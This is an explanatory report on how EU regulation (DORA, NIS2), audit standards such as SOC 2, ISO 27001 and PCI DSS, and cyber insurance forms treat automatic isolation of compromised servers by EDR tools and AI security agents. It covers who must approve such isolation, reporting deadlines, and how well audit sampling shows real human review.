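DORA also treats interruption as a risk. Article 9(2) aims to ensure the resilience, continuity and availability of systems, and Article 9(3) requires tools that prevent a lack of availability, which a needless isolation causes. The bank therefore has both a legal and a commercial reason to limit automatic isolation on its most important systems.

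### Is an isolation a change?

The apparent conflict in Article 9(4) depends on whether containment counts as a change, which varies with the action. Blocking an address usually means adding a firewall rule, which is clearly a security parameter. Disabling an account fits better under Article 20 of the delegated regulation, which treats temporary deactivation as a stage in an account's life.

Isolating a server is the least certain case. It changes what the server can reach, and a strict auditor might call that a change to a system. But the bank installed and tested its EDR software long before the attack, and using it as intended is arguably not a change. The delegated regulation gives this view some support, because Article 13(j) lists measures "to temporarily isolate" networks and devices among a firm's network security tools, separately from the change-management rules in Article 17.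 If isolation isn't a change, only DORA's incident rules apply to it, and those require speed and records but no approval of the individual action.

If isolation is a change, Article 17 seems to allow approval afterwards. Point (f) requires firms to have procedures for managing emergency changes with adequate safeguards, and point (g) requires procedures to "document, re-evaluate, assess, and approve emergency changes after their implementation". Approval after implementation would make little sense if these changes always needed approval beforehand. The most natural reading is that the isolation can run at 02:14 and be approved in the morning. This reconciles the two parts of Article 9(4), because somebody still approves the change.

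Neither regulation defines an emergency change, sets a deadline for approving one, or specifies what happens if the approver refuses. It would be sensible for the bank to then lift the isolation and correct the automated rule that caused it, and Article 17(1)(e) does require fall-back procedures for changes that fail. But the server may have been offline for hours by the time someone refuses, so approval after the event helps correct the system but only sometimes helps undo the harm.

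Frequent isolation is also a problem, because a bank whose software isolates machines 200 times a year would have 200 emergency changes to approve. A supervisor could reasonably ask why changes made four times a week still count as exceptions. Whoever approves them will be tempted to sign in batches, and auditors who sample the change records would learn little from the signatures about how carefully anyone reviewed each change.

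For frequent actions, it makes more sense to treat the isolation rule, rather than each isolation, as the change. The bank writes the rule in March, tests it on a few machines, assesses what a false alarm would do, and has it approved under the ordinary procedure. When the software isolates a server in June, it applies the approved rule, so no new change takes place. DORA does not expressly provide for this arrangement, but Article 9(4)(b) would have little practical use if each automated isolation needed prior approval.

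This argument works only if the rule is specific enough to test, such as "Isolate a server when this detector reports mass encryption, except for the machines on this list". Nobody can test a rule like "Let the agent take whatever steps it considers necessary", because the steps are not known in advance. If a general-purpose agent plans its own response, a bank would be safer pre-authorising a short list of actions and approving anything else individually, before or after it runs. Replacing the agent's language model would then also be a change, since the tests in March covered a different model.

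### Whose approval counts

If the bank chooses prior approval, the on-duty analyst's approval may not satisfy the change rules. Article 17(1)(b) of the delegated regulation requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. If the SOC runs the agent that proposes the isolation, and the SOC's analyst accepts it, the SOC has requested, approved and implemented the change.

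A bank could require an SOC analyst to approve every isolation, which would slow its defences, and still need a second approval from someone outside the SOC. An automatic isolation that an independent change manager reviews afterwards would fit Article 17 better. The analyst's approval could still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as preventing needless outages, but it may not satisfy the change rules.

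A change manager who is independent of the SOC is less likely to share its habits or to want to protect its statistics, but may also know less about ransomware. The delegated regulation only partly addresses this, by requiring clear roles and an assessment of the change. It doesn't require the approver to have seen the evidence behind the alert.

The approver also needs to know who or what isolated a server. Article 20 of the delegated regulation requires firms to uniquely identify the people and systems that access their information, and Article 21 restricts shared accounts. If an agent used an administrator's login, it would look as if the administrator had isolated the server. The agent should have its own identity, so that the approver can distinguish its actions from the analyst's in the log.

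### The reporting clocks

Both laws require companies to report serious incidents, called "significant" in NIS2 and "major" in DORA, in three steps. A separate act, Delegated Regulation 2025/301, sets DORA's deadlines in hours. According to the recitals in the text the Commission sent to the Council of the EU, these time limits should be at least equivalent in effect to those in NIS2.

| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
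|---|---|---|
| First | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident | Initial notification within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Second | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification |
| Last | Final report within one month of the 72-hour notification | Final report within one month of the latest intermediate report |

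The 24-hour limit in the DORA column applies only if the bank classifies the incident within that time. If the bank takes longer, the four-hour limit starts when it classifies the incident.

Automatic isolation makes it harder to say when the reporting deadline starts to run. Suppose the software isolates the payroll server at 02:14 and an analyst confirms the attack at 07:30. The Commission's recitals to the NIS2 implementing regulation treat a company as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, so the company would probably count as aware from 07:30. A cautious bank would still count from 02:14, because a supervisor may ask why nobody was woken for an alert serious enough to take a server offline.

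If the bank classifies the incident as major at 09:00, its initial notification is due by 13:00. The GDPR may separately require the bank to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, since payroll records are personal data.

Wrongly isolating a system can itself cause a reportable incident. Under the NIS2 implementing regulation, an incident is significant if a trust service is completely unavailable for more than 20 minutes. An agent that wrongly isolates the server behind an electronic signature service could cause an outage of that length before anyone opens the alert. For banks, DORA's classification rules set a threshold of two hours' downtime for services that support critical or important functions, but downtime alone does not make an incident major.

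None of these deadlines requires anyone to approve the containment, but they make it useful to record exactly when the software acted. They also give the company a reason to have a person review the case well before the first report is due.

### MDR firms and AI vendors

A bank can pay an outside firm to contain attacks, but Article 28(1)(a) of DORA leaves the bank fully responsible for complying with the law. The bank can't defend a bad isolation by saying that the MDR firm's analyst or the vendor's agent ordered it.

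DORA's supplier rules cover digital and data services that a financial firm receives on an ongoing basis, including MDR contracts and AI agents that a vendor runs in its own cloud. Before signing, the firm must check that the supplier is suitable and assess the risks, including how hard the supplier would be to replace. It must also enter the contract in a register that its supervisor can inspect.

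Article 30(1) of DORA requires the contract to allocate rights and obligations clearly and in writing. For containment, the contract should state which machines the supplier may isolate without asking, whom it must call first for the others, and what it does if nobody answers. Sophos covers the last case with a tick box that lets its analysts go ahead when they can't reach the customer. A bank that ticks the box would be wise to record the choice in the contract, since Sophos could then isolate the payroll server at night without the bank's approval.

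Article 30(2) also sets minimum contents for the contract, including a description of the services, the locations where the supplier processes data, and help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30(3) requires more, including precise performance targets and rights of access and audit. An MDR service that monitors the whole bank will normally support such a function, though a service that covers only staff payroll might not.

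Performance targets can influence human review. A target of "contain within ten minutes" rewards the supplier for quick isolations, and perhaps for needless ones. The bank could balance it with a target that limits wrong isolations or the time the supplier takes to lift them. DORA requires measurable targets, but the bank can choose what to measure.

AI vendors often depend on other suppliers. An agent may send every alert to a language model run by another company. The contract must state whether the vendor may subcontract a service that supports a critical function, and Article 29 requires the bank to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would limit its ability to monitor the service. If the model provider has an outage at 02:14, the agent may be unable to investigate anything, so the bank needs a rule for containment without the agent.

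The delegated regulation requires financial firms that use outside services to keep adequate in-house competence to manage and secure those services. This helps preserve real oversight, because a bank with no staff who understand containment can hardly question what its MDR firm tells it.

### The payroll server at a bank

Suppose the payroll server belongs to a bank that has pre-authorised isolating any server on which its agent detects mass encryption. The table shows what DORA and its technical rules require that night, and which decisions a person has to make.

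| When | What the bank must do | Does a person have to decide? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Approve the response and recovery plans | Yes, the management body | DORA, Article 5(2)(e) |
| Before the attack | Test, assess and approve the isolation rule | Yes, someone independent of the team that requests and installs it | DORA, Article 9(4)(e); Regulation 2024/1774, Article 17 |
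| 02:14 | Contain the attack without delay | No, software may isolate the server | DORA, Articles 9(4)(b) and 11(2)(c) |
| From 02:14 | Log the alert and the response, and protect the logs against tampering | No, a record is enough | Regulation 2024/1774, Articles 12 and 23 |
| Afterwards, with no fixed deadline | Re-evaluate and approve the isolation, if the bank treats it as an emergency change | Yes, someone independent of the SOC | Regulation 2024/1774, Article 17(1)(g) |
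| Once the facts are clear enough | Classify the incident | The rules set criteria but do not name a decision-maker | DORA, Article 18 |
| If the incident is major | Notify the supervisor, report to senior management and inform the management body | No approval of the isolation; these are duties to inform | DORA, Articles 17(3)(e) and 19 |
| After a major incident that disrupts core activities | Review whether the procedures and actions worked | Yes, in substance, since the review must reach findings | DORA, Article 13(2) |

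The ransomware attack would probably count as major even though paying the bank's own staff is hardly a critical function. The classification rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 give special weight to a successful malicious intrusion that may cause data losses. If the server also handles salary payments for the bank's customers, the bank may have to inform them as well, because Article 19(3) of DORA applies when a major incident affects clients' financial interests.

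If the alert was false, most of the later rows don't apply, because there was no intruder and the staff payroll outage from 02:14 to 07:30 probably isn't a major incident. The bank should still record the case. Article 17(2) requires a record of all IT incidents, and an unplanned outage that harms availability arguably counts as one, even when the bank's own software caused it. The record also helps the bank notice if the same rule misfires every month.

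Prior approval would change only one row. The bank's own policy would require an analyst to approve the isolation at 02:14, and a breach of that policy could itself become a finding. The bank would still need the board's approval, the testing, the logs and the reports, so adopting prior approval to satisfy DORA would only add a duty.

DORA does not specify who decides to reconnect the server, although reconnecting it may be more dangerous than isolating it. If the ransomware is still active, reconnecting the server lets it spread. Article 12(7) requires the bank to check data integrity during recovery, which is a good reason to have a person approve the reconnection even if the server was isolated automatically.

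The MDR firm has fewer duties under the NIS2 rules. Its management must have approved its security measures. The firm does not normally have to report an incident on a customer's server unless the incident also affects its own systems or service. DORA lets the bank outsource its own incident reporting to the firm, but the bank remains responsible for it.

Article 13(2) of DORA requires the bank's post-incident review to determine whether staff followed the procedures and whether their actions were effective. The first point it lists is how promptly staff responded to alerts, and a bank could cover the whole list with timestamps alone. Reviewers can also ask whether the isolation was right and whether anybody checked, but DORA doesn't require them to.

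### What supervisors have said about AI agents

Financial supervisors commented repeatedly on AI and cyberattacks in 2026. They favour both faster defence and human oversight, but have said little about how to combine the two when an agent is about to isolate a machine.

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) describes a "collapse of defensive time buffers", because AI models can write working attacks in minutes or hours where experts used to take days or weeks. The ESRB monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The phrase refers to the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers, so it mainly supports faster patching rather than automatic isolation. The warning's more relevant point for agents is that financial firms find it hard to keep track of where they use AI, including in "internal agents", because a bank can't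 tell which agents are allowed to take a server offline if it doesn't know which ones it runs.

In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), chair of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), asked the chief executives of the banks the ECB directly supervises for action plans by 31 October 2026. An annex says that AI-based defensive tools can help banks keep pace, provided the tools have "appropriate governance, validation and human oversight", but it doesn't specify whether oversight means approval beforehand or supervision afterwards. The letter also calls for change procedures, again for patching, that allow urgent fixes while keeping operations stable. A bank that relies on automatic isolation had a good opportunity to explain its safeguards in the action plan, and the ECB intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

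The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) go a little further. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests more automated monitoring and faster, more adaptive escalation to contain threats before they spread. Escalation usually means bringing in a person, so the paper doesn't endorse isolation without one. The suggestions are in an annex that expressly adds no requirements.

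The annex's advice on automated patching may be more useful to a bank designing an isolation rule. The ESAs recommend clear criteria for which patches and systems to include, sufficient testing, monitoring, and robust fallback and rollback plans. Like automated isolation, automated patching can take down a healthy system. A bank whose isolation rule met these conditions could reasonably defend the rule to a supervisor, although the ESAs have not applied the conditions to isolation.

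BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, published a guide to the IT risks of using AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). It is aimed particularly at banks and larger insurers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) says the guide is not binding, but firms must fit AI systems, including language models, fully into their existing arrangements for governance, testing and suppliers. A bank that uses a containment agent therefore has to control the agent itself as well as the attacks it deals with. An agent that can isolate servers is itself an important IT system, and an intruder who took it over could switch off much of the bank.

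On the NIS2 side, ENISA (2026) published initial recommendations in July for national authorities, defenders and service providers facing "machine-speed threats", and plans to expand them with the member states. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, was more restrictive in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. It advised organisations not to let such systems automatically carry out critical actions on their IT, such as reconfiguring network equipment. Read strictly, that advice would cover a language-model agent that isolates part of a network, but not a conventional detector that follows a fixed rule. The advice is not a NIS2 requirement. It also predates the sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks, so ANSSI might weigh the risks differently today. Still, a French company that gives an agent this power should be ready to explain why it departed from the advice.

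### Proposed changes to the laws

The European Commission has proposed two sets of amendments. The first, part of the Digital Omnibus package of 19 November 2025, would have companies report incidents under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and some other laws through a single entry point run by ENISA. At present, a bank whose payroll data an attacker has encrypted may have to send similar facts to several authorities in different formats. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up versions of NIS2 and DORA, *NIS 2 Directive* and *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025), show the proposed wording.

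The second set, from 20 January 2026, would amend only NIS2. It would clarify which organisations the directive covers, reduce the burden on smaller ones and simplify the collection of data on ransomware attacks. Both sets still appear to be proposals in early December 2026, so the existing duties and deadlines continue to apply. The AI Act changes that became law in July came from a separate proposal in the November package and did not alter NIS2 or DORA. Neither set of amendments would introduce a rule on who must approve containment.

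## What do auditors check when they check an approval?

Auditors check whether a company followed its own written procedure and can prove it. The main security standards require a documented incident response procedure, but none requires a person to approve each isolation. Approval appears in their rules on changes to IT systems, where a company can usually give it in advance. If a company still promises that a person will approve each isolation beforehand, the auditor will ask for the sign-off records, but even a complete set is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the cases.

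Most companies undergo these audits because their customers or contracts require it. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and independent bodies certify companies against it. SOC 2 is a US type of report in which an accountant examines the controls of a service provider, such as an MDR firm or an AI agent vendor. SOC here stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. PCI DSS is the card industry's standard for companies that handle payment card data.

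### From a written control to a sample

A control is a measure that a company commits to, worded so that an auditor can test it. Suppose the payroll company writes, "The duty analyst approves every server isolation before it runs."

The auditor first tests the design, meaning whether the control would meet the standard's criterion if everyone followed it. To do this, the auditor reads the procedure, interviews the head of the SOC and usually traces one past isolation from alert to release. The design would fail if nobody was on call at night, or if the software could contain a machine without approval, as Microsoft's attack disruption does even at the "semi" automation levels.

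The auditor then tests whether the control operated. The company supplies a list of all isolations in the period. A careful auditor compares it with the EDR software's own log, because an isolation that ran without a ticket won't appear in a list of tickets. The auditor picks a sample of isolations, asks for the approval in each case, and checks that the approver was authorised and that the approval came before the action. A missing or late approval counts as an exception.

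A type 1 SOC 2 report covers only the design of the controls on a given date, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months. Auditors use the same criteria to test design and operation, according to an appendix on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). ISO 27001 auditors similarly review the documents first, then check the practice on site, and return every year for a smaller check.

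The company has a lot of influence over what the auditor tests. The SOC 2 criteria do not define the controls (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*), so each company writes its own. The criteria come with "points of focus", examples of what a good control might cover, but the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) notes that controls can satisfy a criterion without addressing all of them. The payroll company chose to promise an approval for every isolation, so it will get an exception if one is missing. A competitor that promised only to follow its isolation rule would not get an exception for a missing approval.

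### Which criteria ask for approval

The table summarises the most relevant requirements. The SOC 2 criteria come from the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) by AICPA, the US accountants' institute. The reference page *SOC 2* reproduces the wording of the two relevant criteria.

| Standard | Responding to incidents | Changing systems |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Respond according to documented procedures (control 5.26) | Put changes through change-management procedures (control 8.32) |
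| SOC 2 | Carry out a defined response programme to understand, contain and remediate incidents (CC7.4) | Authorise, test and approve changes, among other steps (CC8.1) |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Have a response plan with containment steps for different types of incident (12.10.1) | Follow procedures that include documented approval by authorised parties (6.5.1) |

None of the incident-response criteria mentions approval. PCI DSS comes closest, in requirement 12.10.3, which makes companies designate staff who are available around the clock to respond to incidents but doesn't require them to authorise the software's actions.

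Two of the three change-management criteria explicitly require approval. The third, ISO 27001, requires only that a procedure exists and applies, although its companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, recommends that the procedure cover authorisation. As under DORA, it is debatable whether an isolation counts as a change. Blocking an address on a firewall is most clearly a change, because PCI DSS requirement 1.2.2 puts firewall settings under change control.

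Even where approval is necessary, the criteria allow urgent action. SOC 2's points of focus include a separate process for emergency changes, and ISO 27002's guidance also includes planning for emergencies. An auditor who insists on approval before every isolation is probably applying the company's own control, or a personal view of good practice, rather than the text of a standard.

### 25 approvals out of 25

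Suppose the payroll company isolated 200 machines last year. The auditor picks 25 at random, a common sample size for a control that operates often, and finds an approval for every one. The auditor will then write something like "no exceptions noted" in the report.

To see what this result supports, let *p* be the share of all isolations that lack an approval. The chance that 25 random picks all have one is (1 − *p*)^25. If *p* were 2%, this chance would be about 60%, so the auditor would more likely than not miss the problem. The chance falls to 5% when

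*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of isolations lack an approval. The formula assumes a very large number of isolations. With exactly 200, the limit is slightly lower, but as many as 21 could still lack an approval. If one of the 25 had lacked an approval, the upper limit on *p* would have risen to about 18%.

Larger samples narrow the range slowly. An auditor would need 59 clean cases to bring the top of the range below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%, which is more than the company has in a year. The calculation also works only if the cases are chosen at random. If the company picks them, or the auditor takes them all from office hours, the sample doesn't support any conclusion about what happens at 02:14.

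Auditors sample partly out of habit from when files were on paper. Approvals and isolations are both log entries, so a short script could match all 200 and remove the statistical uncertainty, but the match still wouldn't show whether anyone read the evidence.

If the software can't isolate a server until somebody clicks "approve", every isolation will have an approval. An auditor who checks that the approvals exist is therefore testing a software setting, and could do so by inspecting the setting and trying one case.

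The sample also contains few cases in which a careful analyst would have acted differently from a careless one. At the 99% precision that Microsoft claims, about two of the 200 isolations would be wrong, and there is a 77% chance that neither is in the sample. In that case, an analyst who studies every alert and one who approves everything unread would produce the same 25 approvals. If a wrong isolation is in the sample, it still passes, because the control only requires that an analyst approved it. Proposals that an analyst rejected would be the best evidence of judgement, but they never became isolations and so aren't on the auditor's list.

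In a 2013 staff alert on financial controls, the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned that checking that someone signed off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the control works. The PCAOB does not oversee SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audits, but the same reasoning applies to them. An auditor could go further by reviewing the evidence from a few sampled alerts, judging each case independently and comparing the results with the analyst's decisions. This takes security expertise and time, and auditors have little reason to do it when the control requires only an approval.

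### Approving the rule instead of the case

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, already has a category for pre-authorised actions, called standard changes. These are low-risk, well understood and documented, and the organisation authorises each type once. Other changes need authorisation case by case, with a faster route for emergencies.

The payroll company could treat its isolation rule this way and rewrite its control: "The software isolates any server on which the detector reports mass encryption, unless the server is on the exclusion list. The head of IT approves the rule and the list. An analyst reviews each isolation by the end of the next working day."

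This control could satisfy every criterion in the table without anyone approving each case. The rule and the response plan around it are the defined procedure that the incident-response criteria require. The head of IT's approval in March covers the change-management criteria if the company tested the rule first and documented the result. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should approve or test their own work, so the engineer who wrote the rule can't approve it. The firm also highlights the testing and approval of patches, which matters for an agent that the vendor updates every few weeks.

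The audit changes too. The auditor would look for the approval and the test results from March, compare the approved rule with the live settings, and check who can change them. The auditor would also check whether the software followed the rule in the sampled isolations. If it isolated a server on the exclusion list, or acted on a kind of alert the rule doesn't cover, that would be an exception even if the isolation stopped a real attack.

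This test is more informative than counting approvals, because a case can fail it for reasons that matter. It also lets people make the decision when they have time to think. But someone giving approval in March can't know that the server will be due to run payroll on a particular morning in June, so the exclusion list has to cover such cases. As under DORA, this approach works only for rules narrow enough to test.

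Reviewing actions by the next working day lets the company act faster, but it also creates another sign-off record. If the auditor finds 25 identical review notes with only the words "checked, OK", they prove no more than 25 approvals would, because the auditor still can't tell whether anyone read the evidence.

### Why companies add a click anyway

Part of the reason is that a ticket with a name and a time is easy to produce and check, whereas testing a rule requires an auditor who understands detectors and settings. A company that has had trouble explaining its automation once may decide that having someone click to approve is easier than explaining it again.

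Uncertainty about blame is another reason. In the opinion piece *AI Governance in the SOC*, Camilotti argues that most organisations with such tools can't say who is responsible when one makes a harmful decision, because the contract, the board and the head of security each place responsibility on someone else. The article recommends mandatory human review above a set level of business impact, giving the example of a server that 3,000 employees use. Naming an approver seems to settle who is responsible, but it may leave that person with the blame.

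Concern about isolating a machine by mistake can also justify requiring human approval. The consultancy RockCyber cites research on guided response, in which software recommends steps to an analyst, to argue that full automation needs a confidence threshold of about 99% to avoid mistakenly disabling critical machines. Microsoft's 99% precision is an average over many actions, so it does not mean 99% confidence in a decision about one payroll server. The argument is therefore better suited to a short list of critical machines than to every laptop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly asks organisations, in its control *IR-4 Incident Handling*, to consider whether automatically disabling a system would conflict with their need to keep operating.

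Audits also favor a slow approval that follows the written procedure over an immediate isolation that doesn't. If the analyst approves the 02:14 isolation after twenty minutes, the auditor sees a complete record and doesn't count the files encrypted in the meantime against the control. But the auditor finds an exception if the software isolates the server at once and nobody has written that into the procedure. A company can correct this bias by adding a control on response time, which the auditor would then test as well.

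### What NIST recommends

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but many use it as a benchmark, including outside the US. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), NIST advises organisations to consider letting their security tools perform some containment automatically, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. It also advises them to consider authorising outside firms, such as internet providers, to act automatically against certain attacks.

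The NIST guide distinguishes recommendations from weaker "considerations". It recommends that staff be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, "instead of or in addition to" automated measures, and lists automatic containment only as a consideration. A company meets the recommendation if an analyst can isolate a server that the software missed, even if the analyst doesn't get to approve what the software does.

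The guide also suggests considering how long a containment measure should last and mentions emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours. An isolation rule could include a similar time limit, so that someone has to decide whether to extend the isolation.

NIST wrote the guide for conventional tools, and its slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* say that the guide does not assume defenders use AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists an update as future work after a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI. The workshop report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from their malfunctions and unintended actions, so it might well cover cases where an agent isolates a system needlessly.

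NIST's separate project on AI in cybersecurity goes further in proposing human checks. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) lists automated lockdown among the ways AI can help defenders. It also proposes human-in-the-loop checks on AI defence actions, and confidence thresholds for judging whether an output is reliable enough to act on. For triaging incident reports, it includes human review and validation to ensure that the actions are appropriate. Its entry on containment describes AI that recommends steps, but the entry doesn't specify who approves them.

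One entry states that human oversight "will be required to maintain regulatory and legal compliance". This is too broad when applied to containment in the EU, but a vendor could quote it to sell an approval feature.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) sets out ideas for the next version. Organisations would define when a person must review an agent's action, in or on the loop, especially if the action is irreversible or high-impact. They would also set up approval workflows and escalation paths. For example, isolating the payroll server might need approval, while isolating a laptop would not. No later draft appears to have come out by early December 2026.

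The same essay proposes that logs include "approvals granted". It doesn't list refusals, although they may come under the wider heading of security-relevant decisions. A company that took the list literally could therefore leave refusals out of its log.

### Do audits reward visible procedure?

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits tend to examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable, producing things that an auditor can check. In a SOC, the log fully records an analyst's click but may contain no trace of the ten minutes spent thinking about the alert. A company that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to put its effort into recorded approvals.

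Power described two ways this can go wrong. The paperwork may become separate from the work, as when analysts investigate alerts properly in one tool and clear the approval queue in another at the end of the shift. Or analysts may adopt the audit's values and come to see prompt approval as their job. The second is worse for security because nobody is then investigating properly.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to US civil rights laws that were vague about what compliance meant. Employers set up visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Judges gradually came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped define the law that applied to them.

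EU rules on containment are similarly vague. The NIS2 implementing rules require a "qualified and appropriate response", and the European Central Bank wants "appropriate" human oversight of defensive AI tools. If Edelman's account applies here, companies will adopt approval buttons as a visible way to comply, and auditors and supervisors will then start to expect them. The criteria in the table have not moved that way, though NIST's plans for approval workflows might be an early step. Courts don't always defer to such structures, as the Amsterdam ruling against Uber shows.

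In the most recent version of this criticism, *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that firms use the phrase "human in the loop" as others use green labels, to make a product look good without disclosing its weaknesses. The paper points out that the phrase mixes two meanings. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information and normally expects no action, whereas a person in a control loop changes what the machine does. An analyst who gets a phone notification is in the loop in the first sense, but a sales brochure can make this sound like the second.

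Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they consider the label likely to be humanwashing. An auditor could ask a SOC the same questions, but would need to interpret a lack of evident effect carefully, because an analyst who reviews 200 correct proposals and approves them all has done the job properly without changing any decision.

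None of these three accounts includes data on how security staff approve containment. Power drew mainly on British public services and financial auditing, and Edelman on American employment law. *Humanwashing* is a conceptual argument without new data. The three accounts explain why an empty approval could pass audits for years, but finding out how many approvals are empty requires experiments and field data.

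### What a record is good for

The best reply to these critics is that records are worth keeping even if they don't prove a careful review, because they can deter misconduct. An administrator is less likely to lock out a rival, or take a server offline to hide something, if the system stores a name and a time that the administrator can't delete. This works only if the records are secure. NIST recommends protecting the integrity of incident-response records and limiting access to them, and it treats incident data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution.

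Records also let a company trace errors. Suppose the software needlessly isolates the payroll server in April, June and September. Each case looks like bad luck to the analyst on duty, but the log shows that the same detector reacted to the same encryption job each time, so an engineer can correct the rule. Camilotti recommends audit trails that capture what data the model evaluated, which thresholds it applied and what it recommended, since a list of actions alone wouldn't show why the detector was wrong.

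A log of automatic isolations deters tampering and helps trace errors just as well as a log of approved ones, provided the agent has its own identity in the log. Approval adds a person who answers for the individual decision. This may make the analyst more careful, and it gives the company somebody to ask about the decision afterwards.

An approval record can also place responsibility on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a machine's failure although they had little control over it. An analyst who had thirty seconds and a one-line summary at 02:14 fits that description. Whoever chose the detector, wrote the exclusion list or staffed the night shift with one analyst had more influence on the outcome, but their name isn't in the record.

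## What do cyber insurers ask about response and oversight before they sell cover?

Some insurers ask on their application forms whether the applicant's security software automatically contains threats. This question favours automatic isolation more clearly than any of the laws or audit criteria do. Questions about human oversight of AI agents are newer, and most accounts of them come from consultants, brokers and vendors. No insurer appears to ask specifically about agents that defend networks. The two kinds of question can conflict when a company's containment tool is itself an AI agent, but a narrow pre-authorised rule, with a person who can stop the tool, should usually satisfy both.

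### How an insurer decides

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a company, at what price and on what terms. A company applying for cyber cover fills in a form about its business, data, past incidents and security. The insurer can then refuse cover, insist on a missing control, charge more or exclude certain losses. Sylvester, of the insurance broker Gallagher, writes that many underwriters require EDR before they will consider an applicant, and that those who want round-the-clock monitoring look favourably on MDR.

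*Does Cyber Insurance promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) explains that the form matters so much because insurers have little historical data for calculating the risk. An insurer can follow up with interviews, site visits, automated scans or audits. These cost money, so many insurers rely mainly on the form, especially for smaller companies whose premiums wouldn't cover further checks.

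Adriko and Nurse compared 68 application forms from the US, the UK and Australia with three security standards, including ISO 27001, and found that the forms gave too little attention to incident response, recovery and governance. An earlier study of 24 forms, which they summarise, suggests that this is because insurers concentrated on controls such as malware defences and backups, which limit losses they would have to pay for. By that logic, an insurer should care a good deal about how fast a company contains ransomware and less about who approves the containment. All but four of the 68 forms date from before October 2022, so they offer little evidence of what insurers ask about AI agents.

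### Questions about speed

The table compares four published forms: Tokio Marine HCC (2026) for the UK, Chubb (2022) for Ireland, At-Bay's *Ransomware Supplemental Application* (2024) for the US, and AIG Australia's *CyberEdge® Ransomware* (2021). Only Chubb's form is for an EU country, and companies in other countries may face different questions.

| Form | On containment | On monitoring |
|---|---|---|
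| Tokio Marine HCC, January 2026 | Does the EDR tool contain threats automatically? | Does EDR cover every workstation and server, and does someone monitor it? |
| Chubb, September 2022 | Does the EDR or MDR tool isolate or block activity automatically? | What share of machines does it cover? Is there a SOC, and does it run 24/7? |
| At-Bay, January 2024 | May the MDR firm intervene, or does it need consent first? | Does the MDR firm see all machines and critical network activity 24/7? |
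| AIG Australia, March 2021 | How long does it take on average to triage and contain incidents on workstations? | Does anyone monitor security 24/7, in-house or outside? |

On an older US form, Tokio Marine HCC asks whether the applicant's EDR provides central monitoring and logging, but the question doesn't mention automatic containment. The newer wording might reflect a change of mind or just a different market. Chubb was already asking about automatic isolation in Ireland in 2022, so the idea isn't new.

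Some insurers ask for less. A 2022 ransomware supplement from AXIS asks what percentage of an applicant's endpoints and servers have EDR. At-Bay's *Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2025) asks which EDR product the applicant uses and marks the question optional.

The term "blocking mode" also appears on several forms. It means that a tool stops what it detects instead of only raising an alert. AIG Australia's form uses the term for web firewalls and data-leak prevention tools, and Chubb's seems to use it for data-leak tools too. Neither form is evidence that an insurer requires EDR in blocking mode.

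A yes-or-no question about automatic containment is hard to answer when some machines are exempt. Suppose the payroll company lets its software isolate any laptop but excludes the payroll server. Tokio Marine HCC's question covers "all endpoint activity across your enterprise", so a strict reader would answer "no". But the form's glossary doesn't define containment, and software that quarantines an infected file on the server arguably contains a threat. Customers of Microsoft's Defender, which automatically isolates only workstations, have the same difficulty. It is sensible to describe the exceptions in the form's comments section.

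AIG Australia's question is more flexible. Its fastest option is an average of under 30 minutes, which a company can reach with prior approval if a competent analyst is always on shift. The average can also hide the cases that matter most. A company that contains 190 incidents in two minutes each and ten in eight hours each averages about 26 minutes, so it can choose the fastest option. The question covers only workstations, so the payroll server doesn't count.

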